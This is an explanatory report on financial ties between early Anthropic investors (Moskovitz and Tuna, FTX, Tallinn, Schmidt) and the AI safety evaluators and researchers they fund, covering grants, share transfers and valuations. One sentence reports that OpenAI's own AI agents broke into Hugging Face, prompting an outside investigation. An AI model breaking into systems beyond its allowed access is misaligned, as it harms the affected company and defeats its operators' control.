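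SEC rules require a company selling shares to the public to disclose any family relationship among its directors and executive officers, down to first cousins. This covers Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists him as chief executive and a director, and her as president and chair of the board. After the share sale, a company controlled by them and the five other co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, though the trust will still elect a majority of the directors. Anthropic must also report any transaction above $120,000 in which a director's spouse has a material interest. Salaries count, so this rule covers Karnofsky if Anthropic pays him more than that. The rules do not require Anthropic to disclose its employees' friendships with the people who evaluate its models.

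## The Moskovitz and Tuna investment in Anthropic and their grants to evaluators

Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic came through his wife. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose money he helped give away, invested in the company in 2021, the year it was founded. The couple's grantmaker has also funded groups that test AI models or study their risks. In early 2025 the couple gave their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit that their spokesman has declined to name.

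### The 2021 investment

The amount the couple invested is unclear. Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz put $20 million to $50 million into Anthropic's first two funding rounds. But its account of what later happened to the shares differs from the couple's, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

Moskovitz also served as a board observer at Anthropic. Observers attend board meetings and usually receive the directors' papers, but they cannot vote. If he held the role before May 2024, he overlapped with Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee who was then an Anthropic director.

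Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz was on its board in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. They seem to leave most of the grantmaking to its staff. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists each of them as spending an average of one hour a week on the foundation. Still, the staff who recommended grants to evaluators worked for an organisation with two Anthropic investors on its board.

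### Where the shares went

In the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpted, the couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, said they had moved their stake in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it on the stock market. Longterm Wiki dates the transfer to November 2025 and describes it as a $500 million portion of the stake, in which case the couple would still own the rest. Levine's account is the better evidence because he speaks for the people who made the transfer, though he also has an interest in making the gift sound complete.

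Kevin Bass went further than either account in a September 2026 post on X (kevinnbass, 2026). He wrote that the shares went to Good Ventures, rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. These claims were part of a broader accusation of regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators to serve an industry, against Anthropic and its backers.

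The claim about Good Ventures should be checkable, because American private foundations have to file public tax returns that list their investments. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives the foundation's total assets as $7.94 billion in June 2024, which is too early to include any stock transferred in 2025. The first return that could show the shares is the one for the year to June 2025. Even that return might list them only under the name of an investment fund that holds them.

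The older figures allow a rough check of Bass's claim about the portfolio. When the shares changed hands, $500 million would have been about 6% of Good Ventures' assets. If the shares grew to $7.7 billion and the foundation's other assets stayed at their 2024 level, the shares would be just under half of the total. They could be a majority only if the other assets had shrunk, which is possible because the couple plan to spend down their fortune.

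Good Ventures is the obvious candidate for the recipient, since the couple have used it for their giving for more than a decade and it received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 alone. But they could have saved more tax by giving the shares to a public charity. A donor can usually deduct the market value of unlisted shares given to a public charity, but only what she paid for them if she gives them to a private foundation like Good Ventures. That saving may not have mattered to a couple who give away so much. Levine's refusal to name the recipient would also be odd if it were Good Ventures, which is already associated with the couple, unless he wanted to avoid the sort of criticism that Bass was making.

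The spokesman said a nonprofit received the stake in early 2025, but it remains unproven that this nonprofit is Good Ventures. Anthropic's stock market listing did not have to name the holder, because a company going public must name the owners of more than 5% of its voting shares and this stake was probably much smaller. Large institutional investors must also report their holdings of listed shares every quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027 and may name the holder.

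### What the stake is worth

Bass's $7.7 billion looks like an extrapolation. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, according to Studio Alpha's *the 2tn moral machine*, which is an increase of almost 16 times. Multiplying $500 million by the same factor gives about $7.8 billion. (Good Ventures' net assets in June 2024 happened to be $7.76 billion, but that figure covers the whole foundation before the transfer and does not support Bass's.)

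Scaling up the stake in this way overstates its value, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares. It raised $95 billion in its two funding rounds of 2026, which would have cut each existing holder's percentage by roughly a tenth or more. Allowing for that, the stake would have been worth about $7 billion in May 2026, or somewhat less.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If the $500 million figure was based on the March 2025 valuation, the couple gave away about 0.8% of the company. That percentage of $1.5 trillion is about $12 billion. But the company sold nearly $120 billion of shares in the listing and a private sale alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and almost all of them were new. Dilution from those shares and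 from earlier funding rounds lowers the estimate to about $10 billion or a little less.

This estimate is rough. It assumes that the nonprofit has sold none of its shares, and it would be too low if the $500 million figure was based on an earlier, lower valuation of the company. The New York Times said only that the stake would be worth billions. By this estimate, the shares are now worth more than everything Good Ventures owned in June 2024.

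### The grants

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015. Tuna told Stanford PACS that one of its aims is to show what frontier systems can do, including by paying for tests of their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological research. The table lists some of its grants to evaluators and related research groups, several of which also do other work.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose |
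|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | 2022 | $265,000 | General support |
| Alignment Research Center | November 2022 | $1.25 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | June 2022 | $1.96 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | February 2023 | $189,000 | General support |
| Epoch AI | April 2023 | $6.92 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | April 2024 | $4.13 million | General support |
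| Epoch AI | March 2025 | $70,000 | Improving a mathematics benchmark |
| Epoch AI | April 2025 | $8.5 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | March 2026 | $2.74 million | Public tracker of data centres |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | $22.73 million | General support |
| Cambridge in America | 2023 to 2025 | $518,000 | Benchmark for AI agents |
| FAR AI | 2025 or earlier | $2.4 million | Alignment research |
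| RAND | September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a joint project with METR |
| Redwood Research | by September 2026 | $36 million | AI safety research |

Some of this money may not have come from Moskovitz and Tuna. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors, who gave more than $200 million through it in 2025 and may have funded some of these grants in part or in full. The early grants are more likely to have come from the couple, because the organisation worked mainly for them at the time.

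Epoch AI is the clearest case of dependence on Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants totalling about $47.8 million from Coefficient Giving, or about 96% of the total, and about $2.2 million from all other donors whose amounts are given. Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch AI's full income is lower, because Epoch AI also sells research and consulting, leaves small donations off the list and gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Even so, this is far above the minority share that Coefficient Giving says many strong grantees prefer. The October 2026 payment is almost exactly a third of the three-year, $68 million grant that Coefficient Giving announced in September, so it is probably the first instalment.

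Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investor in Anthropic could gain from a damaging report on its main rival, so the funders behind Redwood's grant would have a reason to want harsh findings, whereas the usual worry is that donors' shares make evaluators lenient. There is no sign that the shares influenced Redwood's findings, and OpenAI itself chose Redwood.

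The Alignment Research Center grants were small, but they supported the organisation in which METR began. FAR AI's $2.4 million paid for research projects with Ethan Perez as a mentor, according to Open Philanthropy. Perez has worked at Anthropic, so the couple's grantmaker was again funding work connected to a company they had invested in. The grant was for alignment research, though, and did not require FAR AI to judge any developer.

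The Cambridge grant came from a 2023 programme that invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. It funded two years of work on a test of how well agents do data science, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark*. A donor would find it harder to bias this sort of work than a confidential review of a company's safety practices. Other researchers can run a published benchmark on any model and check whether they get the same scores, although they cannot see which other benchmarks the funder turned down.

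Most of the earlier grants depended little on Anthropic's share price. The grants up to 2024 came from the fortune Moskovitz had made at Facebook. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures sold about $2 billion of publicly traded securities that had cost $235 million, and none of these were Anthropic shares because the company was still private. The large grants of 2026 could be more closely tied to Anthropic's share price, since donors who expect to have billions more to give can afford to spend their existing money faster.

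### The $10 million that went to RAND

METR does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, but critics say the couple's money reaches it through RAND. In September 2026, Gyges wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's most recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He compared the arrangement to a shell game. He thought RAND had probably received the money on the unspoken understanding that it would end up at METR, but acknowledged that he could not prove this.

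In September 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave RAND $10 million over three years for its work on Canary, as Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* shows. Canary is a joint project of RAND and METR that the Audacious Project had begun funding a year earlier. RAND's *Canary* lists the Audacious Project, RAND's own discretionary funds and unnamed partners as funders, but does not name Coefficient Giving.

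However, the description of the gift does not mention METR, and RAND has its own part of Canary to pay for. When the project began, METR said that RAND would mainly study how people might misuse AI systems, while METR would study what the systems could do on their own. RAND could have spent all $10 million on its own researchers. It is unclear from the matching amounts whether Gyges had good evidence that METR received the money or counted a gift to the joint project as a gift to METR.

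The gift also came too late to explain METR's first large grant, which the Audacious Project had made 11 months earlier. METR's partial list of that project's backers included the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, but not Open Philanthropy.

The idea of a tacit understanding is weaker still. Open Philanthropy had already given RAND $5 million and $2.5 million in 2024, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, so it clearly had reasons to support RAND that did not involve METR. It also published the 2025 gift and named Canary in the description. A funder trying to hide its support for METR would be unlikely to name METR's best-known joint project. Gyges is more convincing when he argues that there were few plausible recipients for such a grant. Open Philanthropy must have known that money for Canary could help METR, even if only by strengthening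 METR's partner.

METR could manage without the $10 million, even if it received the whole sum. The money would be spread over three years and is about a seventh of the $71 million in commitments that METR reported for the six months to August 2026.

Moskovitz's money may reach METR more directly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR lists the fund's recommendations among its sources of support, and Moskovitz is funding $29 million of the fund's main 2026 round. If METR gets a grant from that round, some of the money could be his.

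### What giving the shares away changed

If Levine's account is complete, the couple no longer profit personally when Anthropic's shares go up, and they cannot take back the shares they transferred. This is a stronger commitment than pledging to donate shares later, as Anthropic's co-founders have done, because people can change their minds about a pledge.

But the nonprofit still gains when the shares rise. If it pays for AI safety work, the budget for evaluators rises and falls with the value of a company they evaluate. Anthropic's shares rose 7% above their offer price in the first two days of trading, which, on the estimate above, added more to the stake than Good Ventures paid out in the year to June 2024. Stan calls independent scrutiny of frontier AI "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and notes that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to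 add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public.

The couple also still influence grants. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and an evaluator that wants its money has to satisfy its staff. The transfer of the Anthropic shares did not change this and was not meant to.

How much of the conflict remains depends on who received the shares, which Levine would not disclose. If they went to Good Ventures, the foundation that pays evaluators owns part of a developer. If they went to a charity that only fights malaria, the evaluators' funding has no direct link to the shares, although the couple could then spend more of their other money on AI. The couple may have good reasons for privacy, but secrecy undoes much of the gift's benefit for independence in appearance, because outsiders have to trust that the new owner is sufficiently separate from the grantmaking.

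Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that even a fully disclosed transfer would not be enough. He asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded charities that set up the inspectors of oil companies, and he doubts that a nonprofit in the middle would reassure anyone. His test is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the evaluator less after learning about the ties, which is close to the one METR sets for its own staff.

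He is right that good intentions do not settle this question, but his comparison treats all the evaluators alike, and their exposure to these donors varies widely. A reasonable outsider could worry about Epoch AI, which gets nearly all its listed donations from Coefficient Giving, and be much less concerned about METR, which has more than a dozen named supporters and at most an indirect grant through RAND. The comparison also omits that one of these investors has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down.

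### Moskovitz's call for a slowdown

On the day of Anthropic's listing, the New York Times published a statement in which Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He had expressed similar worries about the pace of AI development in several social media posts.

Slower development would probably slow Anthropic's growth and leave the nonprofit's shares worth less than they might have been. Moskovitz was therefore arguing against the financial interest of a charity he had helped to enrich. Founders and early investors rarely respond to a successful listing this way, and his doing so is reasonable evidence that the investment has not silenced him.

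He had little to lose by making the statement, though. He had already given up any personal profit, and Anthropic had priced its shares the day before. He also asked every developer to slow down, and a general slowdown might leave Anthropic's lead intact. His view was close to the company's stated position. In September, Amodei had published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committing Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and suggesting METR as an example.

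Moskovitz cannot make Anthropic slow down. As an observer he never had a vote, and the co-founders can now outvote all other shareholders on most matters. He has far more influence over evaluators that want his money, and they now know what he thinks. An evaluator that hoped to please him would have a reason to make Anthropic's models sound more dangerous, the opposite of the bias critics expect from his investment.

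## FTX's stake in Anthropic and the Future Fund's grants to safety researchers

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, invested about $500 million in Anthropic, a larger early investment than Moskovitz and Tuna's. In 2022 his foundation also became a major funder of AI safety research. When FTX collapsed that November, the foundation's grants stopped, and some recipients returned money they had already received.

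### The investment

Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same circles and both worried about powerful AI. Mutual acquaintances introduced them soon after Amodei left OpenAI, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026). Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, bought about 13.56% of Anthropic in October 2021, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

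Anthropic announced the $580 million round the following April. It had raised $124 million in an earlier round, so Bankman-Fried's companies had supplied about 71% of the combined total. Anthropic had around 40 employees at the time and had not yet released Claude. Jaan Tallinn also invested in the round, as did Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and Nishad Singh, a senior FTX executive.

Anthropic did not mention voting rights or a board seat for FTX in its announcement. FTX held preferred stock, which often carries votes but does not have to, so its 13.56% stake in Anthropic did not necessarily give it 13.56% of the votes. Open Philanthropy had disclosed much more about its grant to OpenAI, including the terms of its board seat.

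### The grants

The FTX Foundation launched its Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. Its staff included Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, and Will MacAskill, one of the originators of effective altruism.

By June 2022, the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million. Bankman-Fried's companies had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, roughly 25 times the fund's total for AI.

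The Future Fund distributed more than half of its AI money through regranting. It gave over 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each and let them recommend grants. The fund checked each recommendation for conflicts of interest and other problems, usually within 72 hours. It kept the regrantors' names private. Commenters on its update noted that this was partly to keep applicants from pestering the regrantors. Outsiders could therefore see who had received FTX's money, but not who had recommended the grant or whether the regrantor and recipient were friends.

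Two FTX payments are especially relevant to evaluation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began, received $1.25 million, as ARC's *Funding from FTX* shows. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). The table lists these payments with some of the AI grants that the Future Fund published.

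| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | at least $6.5 million | Not stated |
| Ought | $5 million | Elicit, a research assistant built on language models |
| Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1.5 million | Alignment theory |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Not stated |
| Anca Dragan, UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Helping AI systems learn human values |
| Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Risk of deception and persuasion by language models |
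| ML Safety Scholars | up to $490,000 | Summer course for up to 100 students |
| Gabriel Recchia, Cambridge | $380,000 | Training models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown, Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether AI systems share human values |
| Inverse scaling prize | $250,000 | Finding tasks at which larger models do worse |
| AI Impacts | up to $250,000 | Survey of AI researchers |
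| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Detecting hidden behaviour planted in a model |

Little of this money paid for evaluation in today's sense. Most of it funded basic research, training and prizes, which would have been hard to bias in Anthropic's favour. ARC was the exception, because it was about to start testing developers' models. For much of 2022, one of its funders was also Anthropic's largest outside investor.

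### The collapse

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, revealing that $8 billion was missing from their accounts. Bankman-Fried had been illegally using their money for investments and political donations. He is now serving 25 years for fraud.

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, less than nine months after the fund launched. In their resignation post, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that paid for them. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported the next day that the team expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its existing grant commitments.

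Grantees that had already been paid risked having to return the money. Under American law, a bankrupt company's estate can often reclaim payments the company made in its last few years if it was already insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Gifts are particularly exposed to these "clawbacks" because the donor gets nothing in exchange. A charity may have to repay a gift even if it accepted the money in good faith.

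ARC decided soon after the collapse that the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it to the estate, minus its legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision easy because most of the money was unspent and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

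Open Philanthropy made its own $1.25 million grant to ARC in the month FTX collapsed. It did not describe the grant as a replacement for FTX's money, and may have been considering it for months, but the matching amounts make a connection plausible. If there was one, ARC replaced money from one Anthropic investor with money from a grantmaker that mainly served two others.

Stanford University also decided to return its gifts from FTX. Fortune (2023) reported that they totaled about $5.5 million and were mostly for pandemic research.

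The Center for AI Safety's case moved more slowly. In October 2023, almost a year after the collapse, the estate asked the bankruptcy court for a subpoena to get information about the center's payments and contracts. A subpoena is often a step towards a demand for repayment, so a nonprofit in that position cannot safely spend any of the money it has left.

Anthropic kept the $500 million it had received from FTX. It had given FTX shares in return, so the estate could recover the money by selling them. FTX's collapse therefore cost Anthropic very little, while the safety groups lost future grants and, in some cases, past ones.

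### The sale of the shares

By early 2024 new funding rounds had diluted FTX's stake to about 7.8% of Anthropic. The bankruptcy court approved the stake's sale that February, after the estate compromised with a group of customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The estate sold the shares in two rounds. In March 2024, it sold 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of the total, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment, a company linked to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, which paid about $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had his first job, paid about $100 million, and its head of quantitative research, Craig Falls, spent another $20 million of his own, as Unchained reported. Funds managed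 by Fidelity paid $44 million. The venture firm HOF Capital and the Ford Foundation also bought shares. Buyers paid $1.34 billion in total across both rounds, a sum Grigera Naón mistakenly attributes to Jane Street alone.

The second round covered the remaining 15 million shares. Huxiu puts the proceeds of the two sales at about $1.336 billion, so the second brought in roughly $450 million. The price was about $30 a share both times. The estate made more than $800 million on Bankman-Fried's investment, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers.

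Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) values FTX's former stake at $43.28 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, 32 times what the estate received for it. Basis Desk is an AI-written news site. FTX's original 44.5 million shares would be worth only $4.3 billion at that price, so the estimate assumes that each share has since become ten.

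One buyer puts the value even higher. Hussain Sajwani, chairman of the Dubai property company DAMAC, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. That is a 60-fold gain, nearly double Basis Desk's estimate. His valuation may be too high, or Basis Desk's too low.

Blaming the estate for missing these gains would be unfair. Its job was to repay customers who had already waited more than a year, and keeping a start-up's shares would have been a gamble with their money. But if FTX had been honest and survived, it might have created a large conflict of interest. By Basis Desk's estimate, Bankman-Fried's companies would own a stake roughly four times as large as the one Moskovitz and Tuna gave away, while his foundation paid for research on the safety of Anthropic's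 models.

### When a shared donor fails

The Future Fund's grantees faced a more basic problem than bias when their donor ran out of money, for reasons unrelated to AI or the quality of their work.

The damage was probably worst for small recipients, because someone living on a grant has few reserves and usually no lawyer. Of the Future Fund's first 262 grants and investments, 119 were for less than $50,000, and many of these paid individuals to study or do research. According to *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, written by a grantee, the regranting programme supported many independent AI safety researchers.

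When a large donor fails, its grantees also become more dependent on the remaining donors. The Future Fund appealed to safety groups partly because it gave them an alternative to Open Philanthropy. In a comment under the resignation post, a team member at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and received $2 million from the fund, gave this as a reason for taking the money. FTX's money seemed to come with more freedom, and accepting it left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. When the fund closed, its grantees had to return to the funders they had hoped to rely on less.

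The same person had privately warned colleagues that Bankman-Fried had a reputation for dishonesty. Lightcone took the grant anyway but found another lender for a property purchase, because a long-term loan would have tied it more closely to FTX. This was a sensible precaution for Lightcone, and nobody the commenter had spoken to expected fraud on that scale. But because the warning was private, other grantees could not act on it. Another commenter suggested that recipients should publish their doubts about a donor when they accept its money. That would help outsiders judge the donor, though few small groups would risk it with a funder they needed.

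### How far the comparison with Anthropic's donors goes

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give away much more than Bankman-Fried ever did, and Transformer reports that potential recipients are well aware of what happened with FTX. In both cases, people with ties to effective altruism got rich very quickly from one company and promised much of the money to charity. An evaluator that relies on such promises when hiring could end up unable to pay its staff.

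The biggest difference is that Anthropic's wealth comes from a real business. Grigera Naón notes that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations from shares that employees had earned legitimately. (SecureBio had received $1.2 million from the Future Fund.) He is probably right, since clawbacks generally depend on the donor having been insolvent or fraudulent when the gift was made, and a later fall in the share price would not meet that test.

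The wealth from Anthropic also belongs to many people, who each decide where to give. One person's arrest could not stop all of their donations at once, as it more or less did with FTX. But most of them hold Anthropic shares, so a crash in the share price would shrink their budgets at the same time.

In that respect evaluators could be more exposed now than they were in 2022. FTX's failure did not stop Anthropic from growing, and donors whose wealth came from elsewhere were able to step in. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, the company and the donors would be short of money at the same time. Evaluators might then have to cut staff just when a struggling developer had more reason to skimp on safety. Grants paid in advance would offer some protection, because evaluators would already have the cash.

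## Other technology investors who fund AI safety research and policy

Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic before Bankman-Fried did and still owns shares in it. In May 2021 he led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists four other investors: Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit now called Polaris Ventures. At least three of the five, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt, also fund AI safety research.

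### Tallinn's investments

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and Fortune (2020) describes him as an early backer of OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, so that support was probably a donation. The same article lists him as a donor to two groups that research AI safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

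Jaan Tallinn's assets were worth about €15.5 billion on the day Anthropic listed, according to *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, part of Estonia's Russian-language business press. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire, so most of this is probably Anthropic stock. Even if all of it were, he would own only a little over 1% of the company. By comparison, Menlo and Lightspeed, two of its main venture capital investors, have stakes of about $25 billion each, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

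A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The 2021 round valued Anthropic at about $1 billion, and FTX paid around three times as much per share in the next round. Basis Desk's estimate would make FTX's old stake worth about 87 times what FTX paid. A dollar invested in the first round would then have become roughly $250. To make his fortune, Tallinn would have needed to invest about $70 million, which is plausible for the lead investor in a $124 million round.

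### How SFF chooses its grants

Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) website. The rest goes through an unusual selection system called the "S-process", short for "simulation process".

Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) first need a small advance called a speculation grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the "speculators" who approve these grants. According to SFF's 2026 guidance for applicants, more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A panel of recommenders then reviews the applications. SFF and its funders together draw up the list of candidates for the panel.

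Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the first dollars would do and how quickly the benefit falls as the grant gets bigger. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much of his money he would trust to each one's judgement. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of delegating the money. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and Tallinn can then adjust the amounts.

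The 2025 round had six recommenders on a main track and three each on tracks for "freedom" and "fairness". A simulated thirteenth recommender averaged the views of the other twelve. Each applicant's total was the sum of what the three tracks and the simulated recommender gave it, so a group could get a large grant from a few enthusiastic recommenders without persuading the rest.

Tallinn delegates most judgements about individual applicants but keeps a lot of control. He publishes the priorities for the round, helps choose the recommenders, decides how much to trust each of them and makes the final decisions. The published figures do not separate his changes from the recommenders' choices, so outsiders cannot tell how often he changes them.

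Readers also cannot check every recommender for conflicts of interest, because Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* names only nine of the 12, up from six of 12 the year before. Knowing the names makes such checks possible. Two of the nine, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, ran MIRI, which received a recommendation of $1.6 million in that round. They were on the main track, and 97% of MIRI's money came from the freedom track, as one would expect if both had stepped aside.

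### The evaluators Tallinn has funded

SFF recommended $19 million of grants in its 2024 round and $34.3 million in 2025, all from Tallinn. Most of the money went to AI. The table shows the amounts for groups that test models, rate developers or do closely related research. These figures come from the 2025 announcement and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

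| Recipient | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $204,000 | $548,000 |
| Apollo Research | $251,000 | none listed |
| Alignment Research Center | $197,000 | none listed |
| FAR AI | $383,000 | $919,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | $1,146,000 | $289,000 |
| SaferAI | $95,000 | $311,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | none listed | $1,022,000 |

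Some of these sums came with conditions. METR had already received $120,000 of its 2025 total as a speculation grant. The other $428,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if METR raised money from other donors. SFF says it introduced these pledges partly to make its grantees more independent, and they do push an evaluator to find other supporters. They also make Tallinn's money look more important than it is. The two amounts recommended for METR total less than a twentieth of the $17 million it received through the Audacious Project.

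Epoch AI depends more on Tallinn. He gave it $600,000 in January 2025 from a donor-advised fund, and SFF gave it another $646,000 in 2026. Together, Tallinn, SFF and Coefficient Giving account for about 98% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount. Tallinn became a second funder for Epoch AI, but the money from both of its main sources now comes largely from people who invested in Anthropic in 2021.

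SFF also funds policy groups. In 2025 it recommended $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and argues for regulation, and $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's political arm. New laws could help or hurt Anthropic, so Tallinn has a financial interest in what such groups achieve.

But some of his grants go against that interest. MIRI wants governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building superhuman AI. SFF also recommended $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks whether developers keep their safety promises, and a smaller sum in 2024 for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies. An investor who wanted to protect Anthropic from criticism would have chosen different grantees. These grants are fairly good evidence that the shares do not control SFF's grantmaking, but weaker evidence about any particular evaluator.

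### Why he invested

Critics often ask Tallinn why he invests in AI when he is so worried about it. In online discussions, he has called the criticism fair and described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

He gives three reasons. First, well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have started without him, perhaps on better terms. Second, he gives away more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his donations more if AI advances faster, so AI shares are a kind of insurance that pays out most when safety groups have the most to do. Epoch AI gives the third reason for keeping part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

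The first reason is probably right about the money, but it accounts for less of what else the founders gained. Tallinn believes the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their early strategy, and he concedes that being able to point to sympathetic investors may have helped them recruit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose early proposal for a digital currency influenced Bitcoin, turned down an invitation to join the same round because he did not want to signal that he approved of Anthropic's plans and worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company. Tallinn says the signalling problem made him hesitate too, and that he discussed it with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI around the time he invested. He still doubts that the world would be better if he had declined.

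The other two reasons are arguments for owning AI shares in general rather than Anthropic's in particular. Tallinn could have got much of the same insurance from a chip maker or a broad fund of technology companies, whose models METR and Apollo Research do not test. Until November he could reasonably reply that shares in a private company are hard to sell, which he has called a big constraint on his giving. Now that Anthropic is listed, he will be able to swap its shares for others once any restrictions on selling expire, so keeping them will be more of a choice.

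Selling would also let him give far more. Giving away 1% of his assets each year would amount to about €155 million, more than four times SFF's 2025 round.

### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt's ties to developers are broader than Tallinn's and harder to measure. He made his fortune at Google, which owns DeepMind and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. He also joined Anthropic's first funding round and was an early shareholder in Mistral, a French developer. The size of his Anthropic investment is not public, and it is unclear whether he has kept the shares. If he has, each $1 million he invested would now be worth about $250 million, based on the rough calculation above.

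Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded Schmidt Sciences, which funds research in several fields. In early 2025 it launched an AI safety science programme with $10 million for 27 projects (Adams, 2025, *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*). Schmidt Sciences said that OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models and the Center for AI Safety offered them computing power. The following year's call for proposals offered much larger grants, the largest of which could exceed $5 million (Cummings, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Opens $1M+ Grants for Trustworthy AI Research*). It asked for work on questions such as why frontier models still learn goals that fail under pressure or in long conversations, according to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*.

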